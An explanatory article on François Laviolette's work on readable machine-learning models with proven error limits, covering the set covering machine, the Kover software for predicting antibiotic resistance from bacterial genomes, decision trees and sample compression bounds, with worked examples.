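# François Laviolette on interpretable models with guarantees: set covering machines and Kover

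## The problem and Laviolette's part in it

François Laviolette (1962–2021) was a mathematician and computer scientist at Université Laval in Québec who worked on machine learning, in which a program builds a model from examples. In 2016 and 2019, he and his colleagues published a method for predicting a bacterium's traits from its DNA, especially whether an antibiotic will still work against it. The models are short enough for a biologist to read in full, often with a single yes-or-no test on the genome and seldom with more than five. Each model has a proven limit on its error rate. The method uses a learning algorithm called the set covering machine, which the open-source program Kover runs on genomes.

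### From graph theory to genomes

Laviolette earned his degrees at Université de Montréal. His 1997 doctorate solved a problem in graph theory (the mathematics of networks) that had been open for 60 years, according to CAIAC's biography for his posthumous lifetime award, *Dr. François Laviolette*. Paul Erdős had posed the problem, about decomposing infinite graphs, according to another award page, CS-Can/Info-Can's *François Laviolette*. Laviolette taught for 11 years at a Montréal college before joining Laval's computer science department in 2002. There he turned to learning theory, particularly PAC-Bayesian theory, which derives limits on how often a learned model will make mistakes.

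Laviolette came to genomics through his earlier work in graph theory. Jacques Corbeil studies the genomics of infectious disease at Laval. In Laviolette's obituary in ULaval Nouvelles, the university's news site, he recalled that in 2006 he and a student needed a graph theorist to help them assemble genome sequences, and found Laviolette at their own university. Corbeil and Laviolette went on to supervise 18 research students together. In 2010 they published a genome assembler, Ray, with Sébastien Boisvert, and a tool from that package was later used to prepare the genomes for the 2016 paper.

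Laviolette also founded Laval's Big Data Research Centre, in 2015 according to CAIAC and in 2016 according to the university. From 2020 he was scientific head of the Québec half of DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a project to find ways to certify machine learning for aircraft, with French partners and firms such as Thales and Bombardier. He died of cancer in December 2021. A second phase of DEEL runs from 2026 to 2031, with interpretability as one of its four themes, according to *DEEL*, a notice from Laval's Institute Intelligence and Data (IID).

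### Why he wanted models that people can read

Laviolette's clearest statement of the problem in his own words dates from the DEEL launch. IID's *AI at the heart of aircraft* (2020) quotes him in English as saying, "This inability to explain and certify AI systems limits their use." He was referring to on-board aircraft systems and any other field where lives are at stake. In the fuller French report, ULaval Nouvelles' *L'intelligence artificielle au coeur des aéronefs* (2020), he set the goal of certifying "hors de tout doute" (beyond all doubt) that an AI will do what it should in the setting it was built for. He wanted to find out whether the certification methods used for ordinary software could be applied to machine learning. He thought everything in certifiable AI remained to be done.

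He made those remarks about aircraft, four years after the first genomics paper. In biology, his motive seems to have been discovery at least as much as safety. Université Laval's *Chaire de recherche industrielle CRSNG*, a sheet about the research chair he held with the insurer Intact from 2018, describes his work in genomics and drug discovery as an effort to make AI interpretable so that it would reveal new knowledge. The sheet also links interpretability to people's willingness to accept critical decisions. It lists new rule-based models as the chair's first aim and foundations for interpretability in neural networks as the second, so he did not limit interpretability to rule-based models.

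The only other sources for his views are memorial pages, which report them secondhand. CS-Can/Info-Can argued that in health or insurance a machine should not decide critical matters without a justification that humans can understand. In its *In memoriam* (2022), the research consortium IVADO recalled his insistence on transparency, trust and accountability. Lyse Langlois, a specialist in organisational ethics at Laval, told ULaval Nouvelles that Laviolette had at first seen mostly the benefits of AI and recognised its risks later. If Langlois remembers correctly, he probably came to the scientific case for readable models before the ethical one.

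### Who did what

Mario Marchand, later Laviolette's colleague at Laval, and John Shawe-Taylor invented the set covering machine and published it in 2002. Alexandre Drouin is first author of both papers on its use in genomics. *Predictive computational phenotyping and biomarker discovery using reference-free genome comparisons* (Drouin, Giguère and colleagues, 2016) applied the algorithm to whole genomes and introduced Kover. *Interpretable genotype-to-phenotype classifiers with performance guarantees* (Drouin, Letarte and colleagues, 2019) added decision trees and covered many more bacteria.

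Laviolette was joint senior author with Corbeil on the first paper and last author on the second. According to the statement of contributions in Drouin (2016), Laviolette designed the extensions to the algorithm with Drouin, Marchand and Sébastien Giguère, derived the limit on the error rate with Drouin and Marchand, and contributed to the experimental protocols and the writing. Drouin alone designed the software and ran the experiments. In 2019, Gaël Letarte worked with Drouin on the code and with Drouin, Marchand and Laviolette on the mathematics, while Frédéric Raymond, who had not worked on the first paper, helped to analyse the results.

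### The prediction problem

A computer represents a genome as a long string of the letters A, C, G and T. A phenotype is an observable trait of the organism, here usually resistance or susceptibility to one antibiotic. Each training example is a pair (x, y), where x is a bacterium's genome and y is 1 or 0 according to the phenotype a laboratory measured. From m such pairs, the algorithm must produce a model h that correctly predicts y for a new genome.

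"Right" needs a definition, and the one that both papers use is statistical. They assume that some fixed but unknown source D generates the pairs, each independently of the others. The generalization error of the model is then

R(h) = Pr[h(φ(x)) ≠ y],

the probability that h mislabels a fresh pair from D, with φ(x) standing for the genome in whatever numerical form the algorithm can read. Nobody can compute R(h) directly, because nobody has access to D. Counting errors on the training genomes is no substitute, since the algorithm chose the model to do well on exactly those. The usual remedy is to hold some data back. Drouin and colleagues trained on two thirds of each dataset in 2016, counted errors on the remaining third, and repeated this for ten random splits.

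The danger is overfitting, where a model matches chance patterns in the training data and then fails on new genomes. The risk grows with the number of patterns the model can choose from, which is huge in genomics. The 2016 study had 17 datasets, each for one antibiotic and one of four species, including the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and pneumococcal pneumonia. Each dataset had 111 to 556 genomes and 10 million to 123 million k-mers, the short stretches of DNA used as features. Every dataset therefore had at least about 18,000 features per genome.

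Suppose that 123 million features were noise, each present or absent in a genome by the toss of a coin. With 20 genomes, a given feature would match all the labels by luck about once in a million (2²⁰) times, so one would expect well over a hundred perfect but worthless predictors. With 111 genomes, no single feature would match all the labels by luck, but a model that adds up weights over millions of features could still reproduce almost any set of labels, including random ones. Real k-mers are far from independent coin tosses, which makes the problem less severe than this calculation suggests but does not remove it. In 2019, Drouin and colleagues used the name "fat data" for such datasets, which have far more features than examples.

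### Genomes as sets of k-mers

Geneticists have usually compared genomes by lining them up and listing the single positions at which they differ. Aligning many genomes is slow. It also goes wrong when large pieces have moved, which often happens in bacteria. Their genes get inserted, deleted, duplicated or flipped, and they pick up whole genes from their neighbours. A gene missing from the reference genome has no position there to compare.

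The k-mer representation does not require alignment. A k-mer is a stretch of k consecutive letters, so the string ATGGCA contains four 3-mers: ATG, TGG, GGC and GCA. Kover's studies use k = 31. The software lists every 31-letter stretch that occurs in the training genomes and records, for each genome, a 1 if the stretch is present and a 0 if it is absent. There are 4³¹ possible stretches, more than four billion billion, but the software ignores those that never occur in the data because they cannot separate one group from the other. A gene that has moved to another part of the chromosome keeps nearly all of its k-mers. The method also does not need a list of known resistance genes, unlike some other prediction methods.

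The k-mer length is a compromise, because very short k-mers occur in too many places in a genome to identify a single location, while very long ones are so specific that few genomes share them. Drouin and colleagues chose 31 based on earlier work on bacterial genomes. To check this choice, they let cross-validation (repeated training and scoring on different parts of the training data) choose among six lengths from 15 to 91, and accuracy did not change significantly.

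The drawback of k-mers is that they are redundant. A single letter sits inside up to 31 overlapping k-mers, so changing it can remove 31 features and create 31 others. An inserted gene of 1,000 letters contains 970 k-mers, which are all present or absent together. Many of the 123 million k-mers therefore carry the same information, and it is often impossible to tell from the data which of several a model should use. Other researchers have proposed unitigs, sequences of variable length that each represent one distinct pattern of presence and absence. Drouin and colleagues knew of these but kept k-mers for their simplicity. They also acknowledged in the 2016 paper that the number of copies of a sequence in a genome, which a 1 or 0 does not record, could matter for some traits.

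### What counts as interpretable

The 2016 paper makes two observations, which it rightly presents as only "an attempt to obtain a clear definition of interpretability". The first is that people can follow a model made of rules, such as "this k-mer is present", because a prediction amounts to answering a few questions. Linear models and neural networks are hard to follow because they compute weighted combinations of their inputs. The second is that an interpretable model must also be sparse, meaning that it uses few features. A decision tree with 500 questions is made entirely of rules, but it is too large for people to read.

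Sparsity also has a practical use. If a model depends on three k-mers, a laboratory can test for them by PCR (polymerase chain reaction, a routine way of copying a chosen piece of DNA until there is enough to detect) instead of sequencing the genome. Each unnecessary k-mer adds to the cost of validation and may lead a biologist to investigate the wrong gene.

This definition is reasonable, but it is an assumption, as neither paper measured how well biologists understand the models. Readers also can't interpret a string of 31 letters until someone has looked up which gene it comes from, so the readability of a Kover model depends partly on databases of annotated genomes.

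The common alternative is to train an opaque model and explain it afterwards, for instance by estimating which inputs weighed most in a prediction. Such an explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. A short rule model avoids this problem because the rules a biologist reads are the ones that produce the prediction. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University has spent much of her career arguing that black boxes should be replaced with transparent models that are still accurate (Quanta Magazine, *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*). Leblanc (2023) complains in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, a position paper from Laval, that researchers build explanation techniques for black boxes while those who favour interpretable models ignore the same tools. Kover is a partial exception, since Drouin and his co-authors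 score each rule by how much it contributes to the predictions.

### What "guarantee" means

Readable rules can still be wrong, so Laviolette drew on his training in learning theory to guarantee a limit on their error. The guarantee is an upper limit ε on the generalization error, the model's long-run share of mistakes, and is computed from the training data and the model. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user picks δ in advance. If δ = 0.05 and many laboratories each drew their own training set from the same source and followed the same procedure, at most about one in twenty would get a limit below their model's true error rate.

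That is much weaker than certainty "beyond all doubt". The limit applies to the error rate over many genomes, not to the prediction for any one patient's bacterium. It also treats all mistakes as equal, although calling a resistant infection treatable is usually worse than the reverse. For penicillin resistance in *S. pneumoniae*, one of the 2016 datasets, a predictor that ignored the genome and always chose the more common class was wrong only 7.3% of the time, yet it missed every member of the rarer class. Finally, the guarantee applies only to new genomes from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't hold for a hospital whose patients carry different strains.

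## Learning a rule model from genomes and reading it

Every k-mer gives Kover two candidate rules, one that holds when the k-mer is present in a genome and one that holds when it is absent, so a dataset with 10 million k-mers gives 20 million rules. The set covering machine (SCM) has to pick a handful of these and join them into either a conjunction, which predicts resistance only if every rule holds, or a disjunction, which predicts resistance if at least one does. In an example on Kover's home page, a model learned from 462 isolates of the gut bacterium *C. difficile* predicts resistance to azithromycin if a genome contains any one of three k-mers. Trying every combination is infeasible because 20 million rules form more than a billion trillion sets of three.

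### Filtering and covering

*The Set Covering Machine* (Marchand and Shawe-Taylor, 2002) built on two algorithms from the 1980s by the computer scientists Leslie Valiant and David Haussler. Both algorithms are easiest to follow for a disjunction that predicts resistance.

If one rule in a disjunction holds on a susceptible genome, the whole model misclassifies that genome. Valiant's algorithm therefore discards every rule that holds on any susceptible training genome and joins the rest by OR. If some disjunction of the available rules fits the training data perfectly, this one does too, because it includes every rule of the perfect model and none of its rules holds on a susceptible training genome. But with millions of k-mers, thousands of rules may remain, making the model too long for anyone to read.

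Haussler showed how to shorten the model. Each surviving rule "covers" the resistant genomes on which it holds, so the shortest model is the smallest set of rules that covers them all. Finding it is the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Haussler instead used a greedy method, which picks the rule that covers the most genomes, removes those genomes, and repeats with the rest until none remain.

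If r rules are enough to cover a set N of examples, the greedy method is guaranteed to cover it with at most r ln|N| rules, rounded up to a whole number. At every step, those r rules together cover all the remaining examples, so at least one of them covers 1/r or more of what remains, and the greedy choice covers at least as many. After l steps, fewer than |N|·e^(−l/r) examples remain. Once l reaches r ln|N|, this means fewer than one example remains, so all are covered. The guarantee does not depend on the number of candidate rules, so adding millions of k-mers does not weaken it. It is loose, though. With 300 resistant genomes and r = 3, it allows 18 rules, far more than Kover's models usually have.

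For a conjunction, the two classes swap roles. The filter discards any rule that is false for a resistant genome, and the remaining rules must cover the susceptible genomes by being false for them.

### Allowing some mistakes

According to Marchand and Shawe-Taylor, nobody seemed to have tried these algorithms on real data. One obstacle is that the filter tolerates no errors. If a laboratory mislabels a single resistant bacterium as susceptible, the filter may throw out the rule that explains the resistance. Stopping the greedy search early makes the model shorter but doesn't solve this, because it can only leave examples of one class uncovered.

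Marchand and Shawe-Taylor therefore kept all the rules and gave each one a usefulness score:

U = (examples newly covered) − p × (new errors on the other class).

The penalty p is the number of newly covered examples needed to offset one error. Only newly covered examples count because once a disjunction predicts resistance for a genome, adding rules cannot change that prediction. After choosing each rule, the algorithm removes the genomes whose prediction is settled, right or wrong, and scores the rules again. It stops when there is nothing left to cover or the model has s rules. With p infinite and no limit on the number of rules, it is again the method of Valiant and Haussler.

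A finite penalty can produce a conjunction with far fewer rules and fewer errors. On Pima, a standard benchmark with 768 examples, the best conjunction with infinite p had 153 rules and made 262 errors in cross-validation. With p = 1.1, a conjunction of three rules made 189 errors. The rules were "balls" rather than k-mers. A ball tests whether an example lies within a certain distance of a chosen training example.

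Marchand and Shawe-Taylor also compared their greedy method, which learns a short conjunction, with a support vector machine, which separates the classes by a weighted sum of all the attributes. They generated examples with 80 yes-or-no attributes, only five of which determined the class. On 10,000 new examples, the conjunction made substantially fewer errors on both classes. The test favoured it, since a short conjunction had generated the data, but bacterial genomes may be similar. Drouin and colleagues suspected in 2016 that their sparse models did well because only a few genetic variations drive some traits.

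### A worked example

Suppose there are six resistant genomes (R1 to R6), six susceptible genomes (S1 to S6) and four candidate rules. The algorithm has to build a disjunction that predicts resistance. The table shows each rule's score in the first round for two values of p.

| Rule | Holds on resistant | Holds on susceptible | U with p = 1 | U with p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | R1–R4 | none | 4 | 4 |
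| b | R1–R5 | S1, S2 | 3 | 4.8 |
| c | R5, R6 | none | 2 | 2 |
| d | R4–R6 | none | 3 | 3 |

With p = 1, the algorithm picks rule a, which leaves R5 and R6 to cover. Rule b now scores 1 − 2 = −1, while c and d both score 2.

The original algorithm does not specify how to choose between c and d. Drouin and colleagues added a tiebreaker, which selects the rule that makes the fewest errors over all the training examples when used alone. Rule c misses four resistant genomes (R1 to R4) and d misses three (R1 to R3), so the algorithm selects d. The resulting model, "a OR d", makes no errors on the training data. "a OR c" would make none either, but d has more evidence behind it because it also holds on R4, which a had already covered.

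With p = 0.1, errors carry a small penalty, so b is selected first. Only R6 remains, c and d tie again with a score of 1, and the tiebreaker again selects d. The result is "b OR d", which misclassifies S1 and S2 as resistant. Rule b is selected ahead of a when p is below 0.5, because b's score of 5 − 2p then exceeds a's score of 4.

The rule "a OR d" makes no training errors, but b would be the better rule if the laboratory had mislabelled S1 and S2. Nobody knows the right penalty in advance, so users train models with several values and choose among them by cross-validation or by the guarantee. Kover's *Overview of the machine learning functionality* suggests ten values of p, from 0.1 to 999,999, the last of which is effectively infinite. Under the formula for U, a larger p penalises errors on the resistant genomes more heavily in a conjunction, and errors on the susceptible genomes more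 heavily in a disjunction. The manual describes this effect the wrong way round.

### Greedy and exact solutions

Under the guarantee, greedy models could still be several times longer than necessary. In 2012, Laviolette and five colleagues at Laval, including Germain and Giguère, measured the actual gap in *A Pseudo-Boolean Set Covering Machine*. They looked for the model that minimizes the number of training examples needed to define its rules plus the number of errors it makes in training. They expressed this as a pseudo-Boolean problem, a set of linear inequalities whose variables can only be 0 or 1. For instance, one variable might record whether the model misclassifies a particular example. They gave the problem to three exact solvers, with an hour for each attempt.

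They used seven benchmark datasets and training sets of 25, 50, 75 and 100 examples, which makes 28 problems. The best of the three solvers found a smaller sum than the greedy algorithm on 17 problems, but never by more than two, and tied with it on ten. On the remaining problem, all three solvers ran out of time and the greedy algorithm found a better answer than any of them. The greedy algorithm never took more than 11 seconds.

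A smaller sum did not reliably improve predictions either. With 100 training examples from a dataset of US congressional votes, the solvers reduced the sum from six to four, but their models misclassified 11% to 15% of new examples, compared with 8% for the greedy model. Germain and colleagues used balls as rules and small training sets, so this is only indirect evidence about genomes. But the solvers ran out of time on 100 examples, so they are hardly practical for millions of k-mers.

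### What Kover adds

Ties are common in genomics. The number of unsettled genomes shrinks with each step, so more rules get the same score, and k-mers are so redundant that the tiebreaker often cannot separate them. Kover then picks one of the tied rules at random for the model and saves the others, up to 10,000 by default, as equivalent rules. It doesn't use these to make predictions, but they help with interpretation.

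Rules are "equivalent" here if they tie on both criteria, even if they hold on different genomes. In the worked example, a rule that held on R1, R5 and R6 would tie with d once a was in the model. A biologist should therefore check that equivalent k-mers come from the same part of the genome before treating them as one finding.

Kover also reports the importance of each rule. For a disjunction, this is the share of the genomes predicted resistant on which the rule holds. The model "a OR d" predicts resistance for six training genomes. Rule a holds on four of them and rule d on three, so their importances are 0.67 and 0.5. These add up to more than 1 because both rules hold on R4. For the figures in the 2019 paper, Drouin and colleagues rescaled the values to sum to 1, which would give 0.57 and 0.43 here. For a conjunction, importance is the share of the genomes predicted susceptible on which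 the rule fails. Importance measures a rule's influence on the predictions, whether or not they are correct. In "b OR d", rule b has an importance of 7/8, although two of those seven predictions are wrong.

A short model is not necessarily the only good one. In a Kover tutorial on azithromycin resistance in gonorrhoea, two runs use the same training genomes and differ only in how the program chooses its settings. Each run produces a conjunction of three rules, but the two models share only one k-mer.

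To handle large datasets, Kover keeps the table of k-mers on disk and reads it in blocks. It stores presence and absence as compressed bits, which a processor can count quickly. In 2016, training took between 33 seconds and two hours per dataset and always needed less than eight gigabytes of memory. Some competing programs had to hold the whole table in memory, so Drouin and colleagues first cut it to the million k-mers with the strongest individual link to resistance. That kind of filter can discard a k-mer like the one behind rule c, which has a weak link overall but covers exactly the genomes that the best rule misses.

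Kover runs on Linux and Mac but not on Windows, according to its installation page. Its development seems to have stopped around 2022. In early 2025, RepositoryStats' *aldro61 / kover* listed 314 commits (saved changes to the code), the last made two years earlier, while a listing by Ecosyste.ms points to mid-2022. The latest version in Kover's *Releases* is 2.0.7. Version 2.0.6 corrected an error in the score of the first absence rule, so anyone with an earlier version should update.

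### Decision trees

The SCM can separate only two classes, and it must join its rules either all by AND or all by OR. Version 2.0 of Kover added decision trees, which have neither restriction. A tree applies one rule to every genome and sends each down one of two branches according to the result. Each branch can then apply a different rule, until the genome reaches a leaf, which predicts the most common class among the training genomes that reached it. The standard algorithm, CART, picks rules that make the resulting groups as uniform in class as possible, then prunes branches that improve the predictions too little.

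The 2019 tree for kanamycin resistance in tuberculosis combines three rules in a way that no single conjunction or disjunction can express. The first rule detects a mutation in *rrs*, a gene for part of the ribosome, the cell's protein factory, and the tree predicts resistance for the 179 training genomes that have it. If the mutation is absent, the second rule checks for the normal sequence next to another gene, *eis*, and the tree predicts susceptibility for the 860 genomes that have that sequence. The SCM model uses the same two rules and would classify the remaining 45 genomes as resistant. The tree applies a third rule to them, based on a k-mer in the gene *pncA*, which correctly reclassifies eight of them as susceptible.

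But *pncA* is involved in resistance to a different drug, pyrazinamide. Doctors give kanamycin when first-line drugs such as pyrazinamide have failed, so the extra rule probably reflects the patients' treatment history rather than a mechanism of kanamycin resistance. The more complex model fits the data better but is harder to interpret. 81% of the models share at least their most important rule with their counterpart from the other algorithm.

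Drouin and colleagues also trained trees to predict three classes, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae* genomes labelled susceptible, intermediate or resistant to gentamicin or tobramycin. The trees predicted the two extremes well but not the intermediate class. Errors in the labels may explain this, since the intermediate range is so narrow that normal measurement error can move a bacterium into or out of it. A tree was almost perfect on an easier task, sorting 1,200 genomes into 12 species.

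### From k-mers to mutations and genes

The model for isoniazid resistance in tuberculosis has one rule, which predicts that the bacterium is resistant if a certain k-mer, a 31-letter stretch of DNA, is absent. A biologist can find out where the k-mer comes from by entering it into BLAST, a search tool for databases of known sequences. It comes from *katG*, the gene that encodes the enzyme that turns isoniazid into its toxic form. The k-mer and its equivalents all overlap a small region of the gene that contains codon 315, the three letters that specify the enzyme's 315th amino acid.

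When Drouin and colleagues lined up the *katG* sequences, they found the normal codon and four variants, all known to cause resistance. A model made of presence rules would have needed at least one k-mer for each variant. The absence of the normal sequence captures all four, because any change to the codon destroys every normal k-mer that spans it. But a harmless change to any of the k-mer's 31 letters would also trigger the rule.

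The number of equivalent rules is a clue to the kind of variation involved. A Kover tutorial gives the example of the *rrs* rule from the kanamycin tree, which predicts resistance when a k-mer is present. The program lists 31 equivalent k-mers. Each k-mer is 31 letters long, so 31 is also the number of k-mers that can contain any one letter of the gene. When aligned to the gene, they share only position 1401, where they all have a G. Other researchers had already linked a change from A to G at that position to kanamycin resistance.

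The list of equivalent rules is much longer when a rule detects a whole gene. In *C. difficile*, the models for azithromycin, clarithromycin and clindamycin share a presence rule with 616 equivalents, all in the gene *ermB*. If those k-mers are consecutive, they span 646 letters, far too many for a point mutation, so the rule detects the presence of the gene. *ermB* encodes an enzyme that chemically modifies the part of the ribosome to which all three drugs bind, which explains why one gene confers resistance to all of them.

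Sometimes the list extends beyond the gene responsible. For resistance to meropenem in *K. pneumoniae*, one rule has 1,497 equivalents, which completely cover two neighbouring genes. *blaNDM-1* encodes an enzyme that breaks down the antibiotic, and *bleMBL* protects against an unrelated cancer drug. Bacteria generally carry both genes or neither, so Drouin and colleagues could not tell from the training data which one causes resistance and had to rely on earlier laboratory work.

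A short list of equivalent rules can also mislead. The most important rule in the same model has only a few equivalents, although it detects the gene *blaKPC-2* rather than a point mutation. This is probably because close relatives of the gene, such as *blaKPC-3*, share most of its sequence, so only a few k-mers are specific to *blaKPC-2*. Interpreting a rule therefore requires checking where the equivalent k-mers lie as well as how many there are.

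## Computing the guarantee and choosing a model by it

Kover's limit on the error rate comes from sample compression, a theory that Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986 for models that can be rebuilt from a few of their training examples. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) illustrates it with a program that separates positive from negative points on a plane by drawing the smallest upright rectangle around the positive ones. At most four points fix the rectangle's sides, so one can discard all the others and still redraw it. The discarded points then work almost like a test set, since redrawing the rectangle doesn't use them.

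They are not quite a test set because the program looked at all the points before it settled on those four. The theory adds a penalty for that choice, and most of the mathematics goes into calculating it.

For Kover, the compression set, Z, consists of training genomes that together contain every k-mer in the model. One genome per rule is always enough. A short message then gives, for each rule, the position in those genomes where the k-mer starts and whether the rule tests for presence or absence. Absence rules can be encoded this way too, because Kover only considers k-mers that occur in at least one training genome.

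### The proof in three steps

Kover's bound is a special case of one that Marchand and Sokolova proved in *Learning with Decision Lists of Data-Dependent Features* (2005). Their proof is easiest to follow with numbers. One of the 2019 datasets, on vancomycin resistance in *Enterococcus faecium*, has 134 genomes, and Drouin and colleagues used 107 of them (80%) for training. We assume that the model has one rule and makes no training errors, and that the stored genome is 2.9 million letters long.

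First, suppose we name a model before seeing any data: "take the twelfth genome, find the k-mer that starts at letter 500,000, and predict resistance if it is present". The twelfth genome then determines the model, and the other 106 genomes have no influence on it. If the model's true error rate is at least ε, it classifies all 106 correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^106. For ε = 0.23, that is about one in a trillion. If a model makes r errors, we also fix in advance which r genomes it misclassifies. The probability that it classifies all the others correctly is then at most (1 − ε)^(m−|Z|−r), where m is the number of training genomes and |Z| the number stored.

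Kover chooses its model after seeing the data, so the second step has to account for every model it could have chosen. Each candidate is specified by one of 107 stored genomes and one of 5.8 million messages (2.9 million starting positions, each for presence or absence), which makes about 620 million candidates. The probability that at least one bad candidate looks perfect is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, here 620 million times one in a trillion, which is below one in a thousand. If Kover returns a bad model, one of these 620 million unlikely events has happened, and the sum covers all of them.

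Third, nobody knows beforehand how many rules, errors and stored genomes there will be. The proof therefore divides the permitted failure probability δ among all the possible sizes. Size a gets a share of 6/(π²(a + 1)²), which is 61% for size 0, 15% for size 1, 7% for size 2 and so on, and the shares add up to 1. A model with one rule, one stored genome and no errors gets about 0.0007 when δ = 0.05. Setting the sum from the second step equal to the model's share of δ and solving for ε gives the limit.

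### The formula and two worked cases

Written out for any number of rules |h|, the bound is

ε = 1 − exp(−[ln C(m, |Z|) + ln C(m − |Z|, r) + |h| ln(2N(Z)) + Ω] / (m − |Z| − r)).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, N(Z) is the total number of letters in the stored genomes, and r is the number of errors outside Z. The last term is Ω = ln(π⁶(|h| + 1)²(r + 1)²(|Z| + 1)² / (216δ)). Each term is the logarithm of a number of choices, so it measures information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

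The table applies the formula to *E. faecium* and to moxifloxacin resistance in *C. difficile*. The 2019 study had 462 genomes for the latter, so about 370 for training. Both columns are illustrations and use δ = 0.05. For *C. difficile*, the assumed inputs are one rule, a genome of 4.3 million letters and seven training errors, a number chosen to match the error rate that Drouin and colleagues measured on test genomes.

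| Term | What it pays for | *E. faecium* | *C. difficile* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln C(m, \|Z\|) | which genome to store | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| ln C(m − \|Z\|, r) | which genomes the model gets wrong | 0 | 32.8 |
| \|h\| ln(2N(Z)) | where the k-mer starts; presence or absence | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| Ω | sizes unknown in advance, and δ | 7.3 | 11.4 |
| Total, in nats | | 27.5 | 66.1 |
| m − \|Z\| − r | genomes that count as a test | 106 | 362 |
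| Limit ε | | 0.23 | 0.167 |
| Measured test error | | 0 | 0.018 |

The *C. difficile* model is based on more than three times as many genomes, but its limit is only somewhat lower because identifying the seven errors among 369 genomes accounts for half the total. Without those errors, the limit would be 0.076.

### Why the length of the k-mers drops out

The formula does not depend on k. A genome of 4.3 million letters has at most 4.3 million places where a k-mer can start, whatever its length, so specifying one takes about 16 nats. Picking a rule from a list of all possible 31-letter k-mers would take ln(2 × 4³¹), or about 44 nats, and every further letter would add 1.4. The limit for *E. faecium* would then be about 0.37 instead of 0.23.

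A list of only the k-mers found in the training data would be much shorter, with 19.8 million entries for *C. difficile*. The proof doesn't allow this because the list depends on the genomes that are supposed to serve as the test. The messages can depend on the stored genome because the bound already accounts for it. Littlestone and Warmuth's original version required the same set of messages for every compression set. Marchand and Sokolova let the messages depend on the compression set, and thought this might be their theorem's most important contribution. Kover relies on this because a position identifies a k-mer only when one knows which genome it refers to.

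Drouin and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the immense number of features does not make their method overfit. They were right, but the formula does not show whether a short and accurate model exists. If a trait depended on hundreds of small genetic effects, either |h| or r would have to be large, and the limit would rise towards 1.

### Is the bound tight?

The 2016 abstract describes the guarantees as "tight", which is generous judging by the worked cases. The *C. difficile* limit is about nine times the measured error. It does prove that the model has learned something, since always predicting the more common class is wrong about 40% of the time, but a guarantee that a test errs on at most one bacterium in six would reassure few doctors.

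The same ambiguity appears in the 2002 article on the set covering machine. Marchand and Shawe-Taylor call their bound "extremely tight" in the abstract, but in the results section they write that it "is not tight", only "non-trivial", meaning below 100%. Their figures support the results section. On a breast cancer dataset of 683 examples, the machine made 15 errors in cross-validation, and the bound was 99. For the three-ball conjunction with 189 errors on Pima, the bound was 622 errors out of 768, which is worse than random guessing.

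An ordinary test set gives a tighter limit on the error rate. If a model makes no errors on the 27 *E. faecium* genomes held out from training, its error rate is below 0.105 with 95% confidence, less than half the limit computed from the 107 training genomes. Two errors on the 92 held-out *C. difficile* genomes would give a limit of 0.067. However, the sample compression bound uses no extra data and holds for all possible models at once. One can therefore compute it for a thousand models and keep the one with the smallest value without weakening the guarantee. The limit from a test set is no longer valid if the same set was used to pick the best of many models.

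Part of the looseness is avoidable. The proof includes the probability of getting the other genomes right but leaves out the probability of getting exactly r wrong, so more data helps less than it should. If 1.9% of the training genomes remained misclassified, as in the *C. difficile* example, the limit would level off at about 9% however many genomes one added. In 2005 Laviolette and his colleagues published a version that keeps the missing factor by using the exact binomial distribution. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2024) restates it. With the inputs above, this version would lower the *C. difficile* limit from 0.167 to about 0.12, and with more data it would approach the true error rate. The Kover papers nevertheless use the older formula. One can calculate it directly, whereas the binomial version requires a numerical search that Bazinet and colleagues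 found very unstable.

When a model makes no training errors, doubling the number of genomes roughly halves the limit given by the older formula. This agrees with the general rule in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026) that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows with the combined size of the compression set and the message, divided by the error one will accept.

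### The assumption of independent draws

All these numbers are valid only if the genomes are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The first step of the proof relies on this to multiply 106 separate probabilities of success. Suppose the 106 *E. faecium* genomes fell into 30 groups of near-identical bacteria, each group from a single outbreak. A model that was right about one member of a group would almost certainly be right about the rest, so the exponent should be closer to 30 than to 106, and the limit would be nearly 0.6.

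Bacteria come in families of close relatives, and tests across lineages show that this matters in practice. The distribution is also odd because the 2019 genomes came from PATRIC, a public database. "A new genome from the same source" therefore means one that laboratories would have chosen to sequence and deposit there, which may differ a good deal from the genome of the bacteria infecting the next patient.

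### Choosing a model by its bound

Ten-fold cross-validation chooses settings such as the penalty p by training the algorithm ten times for each combination of settings, each time on nine tenths of the data. Bound selection trains once per combination, on all the training data, and keeps the model with the smallest ε. Marchand and Shawe-Taylor proposed it in 2002 and found it generally as effective as cross-validation. A loose bound can still select a good model if it ranks the models in roughly the right order.

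In 2016, Drouin and colleagues found that bound selection needed a sixth as many training runs as five-fold cross-validation and gave models with fewer rules and similar accuracy. The 2019 paper compares it with ten-fold cross-validation on 12 datasets, one per species. These are the four on which the set covering machine's models differed most in length, with results averaged over ten splits:

| Species | Accuracy, bound | Rules, bound | Accuracy, cross-validation | Rules, cross-validation |
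|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A. baumannii* | 0.849 | 2.7 | 0.857 | 10.6 |
| *K. pneumoniae* | 0.950 | 3.9 | 0.953 | 7.9 |
| *E. coli* | 0.818 | 4.6 | 0.830 | 6.2 |
| *S. aureus* | 0.987 | 1.0 | 0.987 | 1.9 |

Bound selection used fewer rules on eight of the 12 datasets and the same number on the other four. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.2 percentage points, and it rose slightly on *Salmonella enterica*. In *A. baumannii*, the model went from about eleven rules to three and accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which is clearly an improvement for a biologist who has to trace every k-mer to a gene.

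The formula favors short models because it adds a penalty for each rule. In the *C. difficile* example, a second rule would add about 24 nats if its k-mer came from another genome. Correcting one error removes only about four or five, so the second rule would have to correct about five of the seven errors before the limit fell. This penalty protects against rules that fit noise, but it also makes bound selection tend to leave out a genuine resistance mechanism that occurs in only three or four training genomes. Longer models are therefore also worth examining when looking for rare mechanisms.

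Bound selection sometimes chooses longer models than cross-validation does, however. In the 2002 experiments, where the rules were balls, it chose conjunctions averaging 18.6 balls on the Pima data set, compared with 6.1 for cross-validation. This is probably because a ball has a much shorter description than a position among millions of letters.

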